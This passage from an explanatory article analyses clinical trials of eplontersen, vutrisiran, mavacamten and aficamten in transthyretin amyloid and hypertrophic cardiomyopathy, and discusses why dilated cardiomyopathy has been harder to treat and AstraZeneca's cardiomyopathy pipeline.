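| Tafamidis | Pfizer | Stabiliser | Daily capsule | Approved 2019 |
| Acoramidis | BridgeBio | Stabiliser | Tablets twice a day | Approved 2024 |
| Vutrisiran | Alnylam | Silencer (siRNA) | Injection every 12 weeks | Approved 2025 |
| Eplontersen | AstraZeneca and Ionis | Silencer (antisense) | Injection every 4 weeks | Failed phase 3 in 2026 |

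Neither type of drug completely stops amyloid from forming, and neither is designed to remove the fibres already in the heart. Many patients therefore get worse on a stabiliser, and doctors hoped that adding a silencer would slow the disease further.

AstraZeneca paid Ionis $200 million upfront for a share of eplontersen in 2021. Regulators in more than 20 countries have since approved it, as Wainua or Wainzua, for the nerve damage that inherited TTR mutations can cause. The early evidence that it helped the heart was thin. *Emerging, novel gene-modulating therapies for transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy* describes an analysis of 49 patients from the nerve-damage trial who also had heart disease. After 65 weeks, their hearts pumped blood somewhat better than those of 30 placebo patients, but the placebo patients came from an earlier trial.

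### What CARDIO-TTRansform found

Fontana and Masri (2026) reported the full results of the heart trial, CARDIO-TTRansform, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Between March 2020 and July 2023, 130 centres in 20 countries enrolled people with ATTR-CM and a history of heart failure. Their average age was 76, and nine in ten were men. They received eplontersen or a placebo every four weeks for 140 weeks, and could take any other approved treatment. At the start, 57% were taking a stabiliser, which was tafamidis in every case, and another 24% started one during the trial.

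The main endpoint combined cardiovascular deaths with repeated cardiovascular events, such as hospital stays for heart failure, heart attacks and strokes. The researchers compared the groups using a rate ratio, the event rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. A ratio below 1 means events were less frequent on the drug.

| Result by week 140 | Eplontersen (715 patients) | Placebo (717 patients) | Comparison (95% CI) |
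|---|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint events | 381 | 392 | Rate ratio 0.89 (0.73 to 1.09) |
| Patients with at least one | 29.4% | 32.2% | |
| Deaths from any cause | 111 | 130 | Hazard ratio 0.77 (0.60 to 0.99) |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 85 | 86 | Hazard ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Change in distance walked in six minutes | −27.5 m | −47.3 m | 19.7 m better (9.9 to 29.6) |
| Change in quality of life (0 to 100) | −5.4 | −9.4 | 4.0 points better (2.0 to 6.0) |

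The main result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and the raw difference was only 11 events. The rate ratio is lower than the raw numbers suggest because the analysis adjusted for slightly sicker patients in the eplontersen group, and because more placebo patients died or left the trial early. The main analysis counted 74 cardiovascular deaths on eplontersen and 70 on placebo. The table also includes deaths that researchers found after they stopped counting other events for those patients.

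The trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in cardiovascular events if placebo patients averaged about 0.48 events each. They averaged 0.45, so a shortage of events does not explain the failure. However, the confidence interval includes a 20% reduction, so the trial did not rule out a benefit of that size.

As a silencer should, eplontersen lowered TTR, with a 77% reduction at the end of the trial after adjusting for the change on placebo. Serious side effects occurred in 58% of patients on the drug and 59% on placebo.

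The difference in deaths from any cause, which looks like the best result in the table, is weaker evidence than it seems. There were 19 fewer deaths on eplontersen but only one fewer cardiovascular death, so nearly all the difference came from other causes, such as cancer and infection. (The subtraction is approximate because the trial counted heart transplants as cardiovascular deaths.) A stronger heart might help a patient survive an otherwise fatal infection, but chance is at least as likely an explanation.

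The walking and quality-of-life results are more convincing because both differences are large compared with their margins of error, though both are modest. The average quality-of-life benefit was four points, and doctors usually treat five as the smallest change a patient would notice. At a heart failure meeting that October, Brett Sperry, one of the trial's investigators, argued that eplontersen could help patients maintain how they feel and function, particularly if they took it without a stabiliser (Livingston, 2026, *Eplontersen Fails to Achieve Primary Endpoint, Improves KCCQ and 6MWT in ATTR-CM*).

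### How two opposite results average to 0.88

The results differed greatly between patients who were taking a stabiliser at the start and those who were not, which the overall rate ratio does not show. Among patients on a stabiliser, there were more events with eplontersen than with placebo (209 compared with 171), while among the others there were fewer (172 compared with 221).

To combine two subgroups, statisticians average the logarithms of the rate ratios and give more weight to the more precise one. The width of the 95% confidence interval gives the standard error, and the weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard error:

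standard error = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) ÷ 3.92

| At the start of the trial | Patients | Rate ratio (95% CI) | ln of rate ratio | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a stabiliser | 819 | 1.14 (0.85 to 1.53) | 0.131 | 0.150 | 44 |
| Not on a stabiliser | 613 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.93) | −0.342 | 0.139 | 52 |

The weighted average of the log rate ratios is (44 × 0.131 − 52 × 0.342) ÷ 96, or about −0.125. This corresponds to a rate ratio of 0.88, almost the same as the trial's 0.89. The smaller subgroup has more weight because its patients were sicker and had more events.

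### Why the 0.71 cannot rescue the trial

A 29% reduction in events would be a good result for a heart drug. AstraZeneca's *Update on CARDIO-TTRansform Phase III trial* called the reduction "nominally significant", meaning that its p-value of 0.012 would have counted as statistically significant if this had been the only test.

It was one of 17 subgroup results, for groups defined by such things as age, sex and region. Even if eplontersen had no effect in anyone, about one of the 17 would be expected to cross the usual threshold for significance, in one direction or the other. The researchers had also fixed the order of their tests in advance, and once the main endpoint missed, no later result could count as confirmed. That order included a test of patients on stabilisers, but not one of patients without them.

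Two groups crossed it. The other was patients at the mildest of three disease stages, whose rate ratio was even better at 0.63, compared with 1.20 and 1.16 at the two later stages. Nobody can be sure whether stabiliser use, disease stage or something else explains the pattern. The two stabiliser groups differed in other ways, including where patients lived, with 73% of those without a stabiliser in Europe and 64% of those with one in North America.

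The 0.71 includes patients who took a stabiliser as well as eplontersen. García-Pavía and colleagues found that 57% of the "no stabiliser" group started one during the trial, in equal proportions on eplontersen and placebo. They argue that this would make eplontersen look less effective than it is by itself. They are probably right if the two types of drug duplicate each other's effects, but the trial doesn't show by how much.

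Even so, the benefit without a stabiliser is probably real. The researchers planned the comparison in advance and balanced stabiliser use between the treatment groups. The difference between the two rate ratios has a p-value of 0.017, and quality of life followed the same pattern, with a benefit of 7.6 points without a stabiliser and 1.1 with one. An earlier trial of vutrisiran had a similar result. But this benefit is not enough to make eplontersen an attractive product. The trial compared it with a placebo, not with tafamidis, so the results give doctors no reason to prescribe it in place of a stabiliser. Doctors who want a silencer can already choose vutrisiran, which succeeded in its trial and needs fewer injections.

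### Why HELIOS-B succeeded

Regulators approved vutrisiran based on HELIOS-B, a trial less than half the size of CARDIO-TTRansform. In *Gene Silencer Therapy in Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy*, Gillmore, Hamatani and colleagues (2026) compared the two trials using the HELIOS-B endpoint, which counted deaths from any cause.

| | HELIOS-B (vutrisiran) | CARDIO-TTRansform (eplontersen) |
|---|---|---|
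| Patients | 654 | 1,432 |
| Enrolment ended | August 2021 | July 2023 |
| On a stabiliser at the start | 40% | 57% |
| Started one during the trial | 13% | 24% |
| Marked limits on physical activity | 9.5% | 17% |
| On an SGLT2 drug, such as dapagliflozin | 3% | 19% |
| Fall in TTR, not adjusted for placebo | 81% | 72% |
| Rate ratio, all patients | 0.72 (0.56 to 0.93) | 0.86 (0.71 to 1.05) |
| Rate ratio, no stabiliser at the start | 0.67 (0.49 to 0.93) | 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92) |
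| Rate ratio, stabiliser at the start | 0.79 (0.51 to 1.21) | 1.06 (0.80 to 1.41) |

Eplontersen would have missed the HELIOS-B endpoint too, so the choice of endpoint did not decide the outcome. The two overall results, 0.72 and 0.86, are also closer than they seem when one trial is called a success and the other a failure. If the drugs worked equally well, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance 28% of the time. When Gillmore and colleagues pooled the trials, silencers reduced deaths and cardiovascular events by 20% (95% confidence interval 6% to 31%).

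Stabiliser use probably accounts for much of the gap. HELIOS-B capped the share of patients already on tafamidis and excluded anyone else who planned to start it within a year. CARDIO-TTRansform had no such limits and kept enrolling for almost two more years, while tafamidis was becoming standard treatment. If 60% of its patients had enrolled without a stabiliser, as in HELIOS-B, its subgroup results of 0.71 and 1.14 would have averaged about 0.82. The upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 0.99, so the trial might have narrowly succeeded.

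HELIOS-B also had more reassuring results on deaths. There were again 19 fewer deaths on the drug than on placebo, but cardiovascular deaths accounted for 14 of that difference, as expected of a drug that protects the heart.

### Should doctors combine silencers with stabilisers?

After HELIOS-B, many investors and doctors believed that a silencer helped even patients already on a stabiliser. That belief added billions of dollars to Alnylam's market value, according to *AstraZeneca, Ionis data spark debate about RNA drugs’ impact* (Gardner, 2026). The day after AstraZeneca announced that its trial had failed, a BioWorld headline quoted an expert calling the combination "dead" (Osborne, *Combination locked out in ATTR-CM?*).

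AstraZeneca largely agrees. Mina Makar, who heads its cardiovascular, renal and metabolic business, said in Fierce Pharma's *ESC* that the trial tested whether there is additional benefit from a second mechanism, and "unfortunately, there isn't". The biology supports this view, since stabilisers and silencers both reduce the supply of loose TTR chains. Once one drug has cut the supply, the other may add little. Eplontersen also lowered TTR to about the same level in both groups, which makes it unlikely that stabilisers stopped it from working. The HELIOS-B result of 0.79 could be due to chance, because it came from only 259 patients on a stabiliser, whereas CARDIO-TTRansform had 819 at the start.

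Gillmore and colleagues are less certain. Current silencers may not lower TTR enough to help someone on a stabiliser. Eplontersen left about 28% of patients' TTR in circulation and vutrisiran about 19%, so eplontersen patients had roughly 50% more left. The trials used different laboratory tests, so the comparison is rough, but a stronger drug might still help. Alnylam's next silencer, nucresiran, lowered TTR by more than 90% in an early trial, and researchers are testing whether gene editing can lower it as much with a single treatment.

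The best argument for combining a silencer with a stabiliser is the reduction in deaths. In the pooled trials, among patients already on a stabiliser at the start, those given a silencer had 33% fewer deaths from any cause (95% confidence interval 7% to 52%). García-Pavía and colleagues suggest that eplontersen kept some very sick patients alive long enough to be hospitalised again, which would raise the number of events. Something similar happened to the sickest patients in the tafamidis trial.

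This can explain only part of the result. In CARDIO-TTRansform, eplontersen patients on a stabiliser had 15 fewer deaths but roughly 40 more cardiovascular events. To account for that, the 15 survivors would have needed two or three extra events each, while the average patient in the trial had fewer than one every five years. Very sick patients often return to hospital, but the 15 probably didn't all return that often in the extra time they lived.

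The trials give doctors little reason to add eplontersen to tafamidis, but they do not show that combinations in general are useless. Pooled across both drugs, the rate ratio for patients on a stabiliser was 0.97, with a confidence interval from a 23% reduction in events to a 23% increase. AstraZeneca would prefer to attribute the failure to the combination rather than its drug, while Alnylam would prefer doctors to see vutrisiran as the better silencer. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted by Fierce Pharma, noted that AstraZeneca's patients were sicker and more heavily treated than Alnylam's. They expect the next silencers to face a higher bar.

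### A known cause and no added benefit

AstraZeneca's point about unknown root drivers does not apply to ATTR-CM, because people who inherit certain TTR mutations develop the disease, and drugs that stabilise TTR or reduce its production help patients. Eplontersen had a better-proven target than any of the failed MASH drugs, including AZD2693.

AZD2693 and eplontersen each lowered its target protein, but they probably failed for different reasons. Silencing PNPLA3 may do too little for people who already have MASH. Lowering TTR does help people with ATTR-CM, but most patients in the trial were taking a stabiliser, or soon would be, and that drug already provided much of the same benefit. A better way of finding targets would not have prevented this overlap, but an earlier trial, or one that limited stabiliser use, might have.

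Researchers still have a reason to look for new targets in ATTR-CM, because about one in seven placebo patients who were on a stabiliser from the start died within 140 weeks. Researchers know what starts the disease but less about why patients keep getting worse when the supply of loose TTR is low. The amyloid already in the heart may be enough to do the damage, or it may speed up the formation of new fibres. A drug that acted on either problem would be less likely than another silencer to duplicate the effect of a stabiliser.

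### AstraZeneca's other cardiomyopathy drugs

AstraZeneca is already testing cliramitug (ALXN2220), an antibody to clear existing amyloid. It binds to misfolded TTR and marks the fibres for immune cells to remove. Alexion, AstraZeneca's rare-disease division, licensed it from the Swiss company Neurimmune in 2022. In 2023, Pablo García-Pavía and colleagues reported a first trial in 40 patients, in which scans suggested that those on higher doses had less amyloid in their hearts after a year. *Monoclonal antibody cliramitug shows sustained benefit in cardiac amyloidosis over 29 months* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that the reduction lasted and that heart structure and function improved. Without a long-term placebo group, these results cannot show whether the drug helps patients live longer or stay out of hospital.

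A phase 3 trial, DepleTTR-CM, is testing cliramitug. AstraZeneca's *Full year Q4 2025 clinical trial appendix* (2026) lists the trial's results among the important ones the company expected in 2026 or 2027. Eplontersen's failure is not strong evidence against cliramitug, because cliramitug acts on fibres that have already formed. But patients in the new trial can also take other ATTR-CM drugs, so cliramitug must improve on a standard of care that is better than when CARDIO-TTRansform began.

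AstraZeneca had also planned to combine eplontersen with cliramitug. *A Phase IIb, Randomised, Double-blind, Placebo-controlled, Multicentre Study* describes a trial in which all 326 patients would take eplontersen, along with either cliramitug or a placebo. The company last checked the trial's registration in June 2026, a month before it announced the failure, and no trial sites were listed. AstraZeneca does not appear to have said whether the trial will go ahead. The company would now have good reason to use a stabiliser as the background treatment instead of eplontersen.

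A smaller eplontersen trial, EPIC-ATTR, is studying Chinese patients with ATTR-CM. Its final data are expected in 2027, according to *Disease-Modifying Therapies for Transthyretin Amyloid Cardiomyopathy*, a July 2026 review. If few of its patients take stabilisers, the trial could add to the evidence on eplontersen used alone. AstraZeneca also has a stabiliser to sell, but only in Japan, where Alexion holds the rights to acoramidis and regulators approved the drug in 2025.

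All of these drugs act on TTR. AstraZeneca does not appear to have a phase 3 drug aimed at the causes of hypertrophic or dilated cardiomyopathy, although both are more common than diagnosed ATTR-CM. Its other late-stage heart failure project combines dapagliflozin with balcinrenone, which blocks a hormone receptor involved in salt retention and scarring. The combination is for people with heart failure and poor kidney function, whatever the cause.

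Heart muscle disease was not prominent in AstraZeneca's plans before the insitro deal. When Makar described the company's cardiovascular strategy to Fierce Pharma in August, he emphasised the heart, the kidneys and risk factors such as high blood pressure, abnormal blood lipids, diabetes and obesity. Now that eplontersen has failed, the company's late-stage work on cardiomyopathy depends mostly on cliramitug.

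## Mavacamten and aficamten: drugs aimed at a known cause of cardiomyopathy

Mavacamten (Camzyos), from Bristol Myers Squibb, and aficamten (Myqorzo), from Cytokinetics, act on a known cause of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy by slowing myosin, the protein that makes heart muscle contract. Researchers linked myosin to the disease in 1990, so AstraZeneca's point about unknown root drivers does not fit this disease well. It fits dilated cardiomyopathy better, which doctors still treat with general heart-failure drugs. A drug aimed at one genetic form of dilated cardiomyopathy failed in phase 3.

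### How a mutation thickens the heart

Heart muscle cells contract using sarcomeres, small units in which thick filaments of myosin overlap thin filaments of actin. Heads on the myosin grip the actin, pull it a short distance and let go, consuming a little of the cell's fuel each time. At any moment, many heads are folded back against the thick filament, where they cannot reach the actin.

In 1990 Anja Geisterfer-Lowrance, Christine Seidman and colleagues found that affected members of one large family shared a single-letter change in MYH7, the gene for the heart's main form of myosin. Geneticists later found mutations in other sarcomere genes, most often MYBPC3. The protein made from MYBPC3 helps hold the myosin heads back, and many mutations in the gene leave the cell with too little of that protein. With mutations in either gene, too many heads are available to bind actin, so the muscle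 contracts too hard, relaxes too slowly and wastes energy. Over years the cells enlarge, scar tissue forms between them, and the wall of the main pumping chamber thickens from about 1 centimetre to 1.5 or more.

In half to two-thirds of patients, the thick wall also obstructs blood leaving the heart. The wall bulges into the outflow channel, and each strong contraction pulls part of the mitral valve against it. The chamber has to generate extra pressure to force blood past the obstruction, and patients become breathless when they exert themselves. Doctors measure the obstruction as the pressure difference across it.

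Before 2022, doctors treated obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy with beta-blockers and other older heart drugs. If those failed, a surgeon could cut away part of the thickened wall between the ventricles, or a cardiologist could destroy part of it with alcohol. Both procedures work well, but few hospitals do enough of them to develop expertise.

### How the drugs slow myosin

Mavacamten binds to myosin and keeps more of the heads folded back, so fewer pull on actin at once. Aficamten binds at a different place but also reduces the number of active heads. In 2016, Eric Green and colleagues gave mavacamten to young mice with human MYH7 mutations and found that it prevented the heart wall from thickening and prevented much of the scarring. This was good evidence, before any large trial in patients, that excess contraction causes the thickening.

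The main danger comes from the same mechanism, because too high a dose makes the heart pump too weakly. Doctors check for this by measuring the ejection fraction, the share of the chamber's blood that leaves with each beat. It is normally about 55% to 70%. Patients in the trials of obstructive disease started with an average of 74%, so most could tolerate some decline.

Aficamten is easier to adjust than mavacamten because it leaves the body faster, so a doctor can correct an excessive dose sooner. Mavacamten has a half-life of about seven to nine days, according to the review *Cardiac Myosin Inhibitors in Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*. The paper *Aficamten is a small-molecule cardiac myosin inhibitor designed to treat hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* gives a half-life of 75 to 85 hours for aficamten. Two weeks after the last dose, about 30% of the mavacamten would remain in the body, compared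 with about 5% of the aficamten.

### The four large trials

The table shows how each drug compared with a placebo. Peak oxygen uptake is the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise. The symptom score comes from a questionnaire and ranges from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| | EXPLORER-HCM | SEQUOIA-HCM | ODYSSEY-HCM | ACACIA-HCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Mavacamten | Aficamten | Mavacamten | Aficamten |
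| Form of disease | Obstructive | Obstructive | Non-obstructive | Non-obstructive |
| Patients | 251 | 282 | 580 | 517 |
| Time of main results | 30 weeks | 24 weeks | 48 weeks | 36 weeks |
| Gain in peak oxygen uptake, ml/kg/min (95% CI) | 1.4 (0.6 to 2.1) | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.4) | 0.47 (−0.03 to 0.98) | 0.67 (0.22 to 1.1) |
| Gain in symptom score (95% CI) | 9.1 (5.5 to 12.7) | 7 (5 to 10) | 2.7 (−0.1 to 5.6) | 3.0 (0.5 to 5.5) |
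| Ejection fraction fell below 50% (drug / placebo) | 5.7% / 1.6% | 3.5% / 0.7% | 21.5% / 1.7% | 10.5% / 0.8% |

### Success in obstructive disease

Olivotto, Oreziak and colleagues (2020) reported the first of these trials in *Mavacamten for treatment of symptomatic obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (EXPLORER-HCM)*. Patients counted as responders if their peak oxygen uptake rose by at least 1.5 ml/kg/min and their symptoms improved by at least one class on a four-class scale, or if their uptake rose by at least 3.0 ml/kg/min and their symptoms did not worsen. On mavacamten 37% responded, compared with 17% on placebo, so about five people need to take the drug for 30 weeks for one more to respond (confidence interval about 3 to 11).

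Some patients did much better than that. The review *Mavacamten in the Treatment of Obstructive Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that 27.4% of those on the drug ended the trial with little or no obstruction and no limits on ordinary activity, compared with 0.8% on placebo. A later trial enrolled 112 patients whose doctors had referred them for surgery or alcohol ablation. After 16 weeks, 18% of those on mavacamten still qualified for a procedure or had chosen to have one, compared with 77% on placebo.

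SEQUOIA-HCM had similar results with aficamten. Patients started on 5 mg a day, and doctors could raise the dose every two weeks to a maximum of 20 mg. By week 24, the pressure difference while patients strained had fallen below 30 mmHg in 49% of those on the drug and 4% of those on placebo. Four weeks after treatment stopped, the obstruction and symptom scores in the two groups were about the same again, so aficamten controls the disease only while patients take it.

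Aficamten has also outperformed an older treatment, the beta-blocker metoprolol. In *Aficamten or Metoprolol Monotherapy for Obstructive Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2025), a trial of 175 patients, peak oxygen uptake rose on aficamten and fell on metoprolol, a difference of 2.3 ml/kg/min after 24 weeks. Doctors had prescribed beta-blockers first for decades on little evidence.

Patients do not seem to need a known mutation to benefit. Olivotto and colleagues had genetic results for 190 of their patients, and only 50 (26%) carried a variant known or likely to cause the disease. If mavacamten had helped only carriers, about three-quarters of them would have had to respond because of the drug to produce the overall difference of 19 percentage points, which is very unlikely. Researchers identified excess contraction by studying the mutations, and it then proved treatable in people who have it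 for other or unknown reasons.

### Approvals and labels

The FDA approved mavacamten in April 2022 and, according to Clinical Trials Arena, aficamten in December 2025. Both are approved for adults with symptomatic obstructive disease, to improve symptoms and capacity for activity. Aficamten is also approved in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom (Cytokinetics, 2026).

In the United States, both drugs carry the FDA's most prominent warning, for heart failure, and doctors can prescribe them only through a restricted programme with regular ultrasound scans. Doctors should not start aficamten in patients whose ejection fraction is below 55%. They lower the dose if it falls below 50% and pause treatment if it falls below 40%. They must pause mavacamten if the ejection fraction falls below 50%.

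No trial has shown that either drug prolongs life or prevents the sudden deaths the disease is known for. Trials of 24 or 30 weeks were too short to test either effect.

### A smaller benefit without obstruction

Patients without obstruction have the same thick, stiff muscle but no approved drug. Mavacamten missed both main endpoints in this group in ODYSSEY-HCM, whose results appeared in August 2025. The trial's planners had hoped for gains of 5 points in symptom score and 1.3 ml/kg/min in oxygen uptake, but the actual gains were about half and a third of those, respectively. The investigators suggested that much of the drug's benefit in obstructive disease comes from clearing the outflow channel. In nonobstructive disease, symptoms probably come more from the muscle's stiffness, poor blood supply and faulty use of energy.

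In the same trial, NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, fell by 58% on mavacamten and barely changed on placebo, yet patients did not feel or perform significantly better. Drug companies often use this marker to decide whether an early result justifies a larger trial, but it can be misleading.

Aficamten then succeeded on both endpoints in ACACIA-HCM. Investigators presented the full results at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in Munich on 28 August 2026. In a release from the European Society of Cardiology (2026), Ahmad Masri, who led the trial, said it had shown meaningful improvements with a treatment that "targets the cause of the disease".

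The improvement over placebo was modest. Symptom scores improved by 11.4 points on aficamten and 8.4 on placebo, and the 3-point difference is below the 5 that doctors usually consider noticeable. Some patients can improve by more than the average, though. Symptoms improved by at least one class in 42% of those on the drug and 28% of those on placebo, so about seven people would need to take it for one more to improve that much.

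Fierce Pharma reported that the advantage in symptom score grew to 7 points among patients still on treatment at 72 weeks. This is weaker evidence than the main result, since people who feel well on a drug are more likely to keep taking it. The trial also ended once 200 patients had completed 52 weeks, so many never reached week 72. Symptoms returned after patients stopped taking aficamten, which is better evidence that the effect is real.

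The trials of aficamten and mavacamten in non-obstructive disease had very similar results, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely, so they don't establish that aficamten works and mavacamten does not. If the drugs worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly 90% of the time for symptom scores and more than half the time for oxygen uptake. Aficamten's greatest advantage may be that doctors can raise the dose with less risk of weakening the heart, but this is also uncertain because the trials used different dosing schedules and lasted for different lengths of time.

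### The heart-failure cases in ACACIA-HCM

Cytokinetics' shares fell by more than 7% on the day the full results came out because the published paper showed more heart failure on aficamten than on placebo, according to BioPharma Dive. Two patients on aficamten had serious heart failure with a low ejection fraction, which doctors expect from this kind of drug. Another ten had serious heart failure without a low ejection fraction, compared with three on placebo.

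If aficamten had no effect on heart failure, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Chance is even less likely given the results of ODYSSEY-HCM, in which 19 patients on mavacamten had serious heart failure, compared with 5 on placebo. Both drugs therefore probably increase the risk of heart failure, and investors could have anticipated this a year earlier.

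Stephen Heitner, Cytokinetics' chief medical officer, blamed the dosing method, telling Fierce Pharma that an algorithm had set doses from the ejection fraction alone, regardless of how patients felt. In the follow-on study, where doctors used their own judgement, only 2 of 390 patients had this kind of heart failure. His explanation is plausible, since all the cases on aficamten came during dose increases or before week 12, and most patients recovered after a short course of diuretics. But the follow-on study has no placebo group, and patients who did badly in the first trial may not have joined it.

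Several analysts thought the market had overreacted. James Condulis of Stifel called the efficacy data "robust", although he expected the debate about safety to continue. Salim Syed of Mizuho pointed out that three patients had died on placebo and none on aficamten. Three deaths are too few to show that the drug saves lives, however, and Cytokinetics reported that 22 patients on aficamten and 20 on placebo had a major cardiovascular event, such as a stroke, a hospital stay for heart failure or a serious rhythm problem.

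Cytokinetics was still preparing its FDA application in mid-November, according to *Aficamten Reduces LV Mass, Wall Thickness in Nonobstructive HCM* (Steinzor, 2026). New scans from the trial showed that aficamten had made the heart muscle lighter and thinner after 36 weeks, mostly by shrinking the muscle cells. Scarring did not change significantly. A drug that reduced scarring might therefore add to the benefit of a myosin inhibitor, although nobody has shown that removing scar from these hearts would make patients feel better.

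### Why dilated cardiomyopathy is harder to treat

In dilated cardiomyopathy the heart contracts too weakly, so a drug that slows myosin would make the disease worse. Some MYH7 mutations cause this disease instead of the hypertrophic form, often by reducing the force of contraction. Researchers therefore need to know what a particular mutation does as well as which gene it affects.

Dilated cardiomyopathy has much more varied causes than hypertrophic disease. In 2021, Elizabeth Jordan and colleagues reviewed 51 genes that earlier studies had linked to dilated cardiomyopathy and found at least moderate evidence for 19. Some encode parts of the sarcomere, while others are involved in the cell's internal skeleton, nucleus, electrical channels or processing of genetic messages. The most common genetic cause is a mutation that cuts short titin, a giant protein that acts as a spring in the sarcomere.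 In 2012, Daniel Herman and colleagues found such mutations in about 25% of patients with a family history and 18% of those without one. Genetic tests find no clear cause in most patients.

Pregnancy can also bring on the disease, and acquired causes such as alcohol sometimes act together with a mutation. In 2018 James Ware and colleagues found mutations that shorten titin in about 10% of people with cardiomyopathy attributed to alcohol, compared with less than 1% of the general population. Many people with such a mutation never become ill. A doctor may therefore attribute a patient's disease to alcohol alone or to the gene alone when both contributed.

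Doctors give most of these patients the same four types of drug, whatever the cause. When the heart pumps weakly, the body releases adrenaline and other hormones that speed up the heart, tighten blood vessels and make the body retain salt. These responses maintain blood pressure at first but damage the heart over time. Beta-blockers block the effects of adrenaline, and two other types act against the hormones that tighten vessels and cause salt retention. The fourth type is SGLT2 inhibitors, such as AstraZeneca's dapagliflozin. Researchers only partly understand why these help in heart failure.

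This treatment has reduced deaths in large trials, which neither myosin inhibitor has yet done, and some patients' hearts return to a normal size. But it usually does not remove the cause. In 2019 Brian Halliday and colleagues reported a trial in 51 people whose hearts had recovered from dilated cardiomyopathy. Within six months, 11 of the 25 who gradually stopped their drugs relapsed, compared with none of the 26 who continued.

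Cytokinetics has also tried to treat weak contraction directly with omecamtiv mecarbil, which makes more myosin heads pull on actin, the reverse of what aficamten does. In a trial of 8,232 people with heart failure, 37.0% of those on the drug died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart-failure event, compared with 39.1% on placebo. The FDA rejected the drug in 2023, and Cytokinetics is still developing it for patients whose hearts are weakest. More than half of the trial's patients had heart failure caused by blocked arteries, so the trial did not specifically test the drug in dilated cardiomyopathy. Even so, weak contraction looks like a much less promising target than excess contraction.

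### REALM-DCM and the LMNA gene

The most serious attempt to treat a single genetic form of dilated cardiomyopathy was REALM-DCM, a phase 3 trial in people with LMNA mutations. The LMNA gene encodes lamins A and C, proteins that support the wall of the cell's nucleus. Diane Fatkin and colleagues linked the gene to the disease in 1999. Patients often develop dangerous heart rhythms before their hearts weaken, and many need an implanted defibrillator.

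Faulty lamins make the nucleus easier to damage as the muscle contracts. The cell responds by activating several stress signals, including an enzyme called p38. Blocking p38 had helped mice with an LMNA mutation, so Array BioPharma, which Pfizer bought in 2019, developed a p38 inhibitor, ARRY-371797. In a phase 2 trial with no placebo group, 12 patients took the drug, and after 12 weeks they could walk about 70 metres further in six minutes.

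Pfizer stopped REALM-DCM in 2022, when a planned early analysis showed it was unlikely to succeed. Pablo García-Pavía and colleagues published the results in 2024. Among 77 patients, those on the drug increased their walking distance by only about 5 metres more than those on placebo after 24 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 24 metres worse to 34 metres better. Symptom scores did not differ significantly either.

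The confidence interval excludes an effect as large as the 70-metre gain in phase 2, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Much of the phase 2 gain probably occurred because people tend to walk further when they repeat the test and know they are taking a new drug.

The drug most likely failed because p38 is only one of several harmful signals caused by the damaged nucleus. The drug left the lamins faulty, so the damage continued and the other signals stayed active. Mavacamten, by contrast, acts directly on the protein that is overactive or no longer restrained. Selonsertib may have failed in MASH for a similar reason, since its target, ASK1, is also part of a cell's response to stress and helps activate p38.

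### Gene therapies

Gene therapy could replace a missing or faulty protein, which ordinary drugs cannot do. Most cardiac programmes use a harmless virus, AAV, to carry a working copy of the gene into heart cells. Tenaya Therapeutics is testing this approach in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy caused by MYBPC3 mutations, and Rocket Pharmaceuticals is testing it in Danon disease, a rare inherited disorder that severely thickens the heart. In 2024 Barry Greenberg and colleagues reported that most of the first seven patients in Rocket's trial had less heart thickening after two years or more. But a patient in the next trial died in 2025 after a serious reaction to treatment, and the FDA paused the trial for about three months. Several companies are also testing therapies for arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy caused by PKP2 mutations. No gene therapy for an inherited cardiomyopathy appears to have been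 approved. The titin gene is particularly difficult to deliver because its coding sequence is about 100,000 letters long and AAV can carry fewer than 5,000.

### Where AstraZeneca's explanation fits

AstraZeneca's explanation is weakest for obstructive hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, as it is for ATTR-CM. Researchers found the cause and made drugs that act on it, and patients improved, though it took 32 years to get from the first mutation to an approved drug. Non-obstructive disease is less clear. The mutations are the same, but correcting the excess contraction helps much less, so something else must cause many of the symptoms.

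The explanation fits dilated cardiomyopathy best, but only partly. Most patients have no identified genetic cause, and doctors cannot say why one person with shortened titin becomes ill while another stays healthy. But researchers have known about mutations in LMNA since 1999 and in titin since 2002, and there is still no drug aimed at either. This is because a tablet can slow an overactive motor protein much more easily than it can replace a broken structural one.

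A company could get around this by finding a later step that many of the mutations share and that matters more than p38 did. AstraZeneca has already looked for one. In 2021 Niels Grote Beverborg and colleagues, including scientists from AstraZeneca and Ionis, reported on an antisense drug against phospholamban, a protein that limits how quickly heart cells take calcium back into storage between beats. The drug improved heart function in rodents with three kinds of heart failure, two genetic and one caused by a heart attack.

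## insitro's search for MASH targets and its IRS1 drug candidate

insitro has looked for MASH targets since 2019, and its own drug candidate, CTRO-1013, is the best public example of the work AstraZeneca is paying for. The drug silences IRS1, a gene that helps liver cells respond to insulin. In mice, silencing IRS1 reduced liver fat and blood markers of liver injury. insitro has not yet tested the drug in people, and the human genetic evidence for it is ambiguous. The company has published very little about heart muscle.

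### The Gilead alliance

Gilead (2019) announced insitro's first MASH alliance in April, when insitro was about a year old. Over three years, insitro would build laboratory models of MASH and use them to find genes that make the disease advance or recede. Gilead paid $15 million upfront and promised up to $35 million more for meeting early goals. Gilead could develop drugs against as many as five targets and would pay insitro up to $200 million in milestones for each, so insitro could have earned up to $1.05 billion plus royalties. insitro also had an option to help develop and sell the drugs in the United States, according to BioPharma Dive.

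BioSpace's *Gilead Forges NASH Deal With insitro* presented the alliance as part of Gilead's effort to recover from the recent phase 3 failure of selonsertib.

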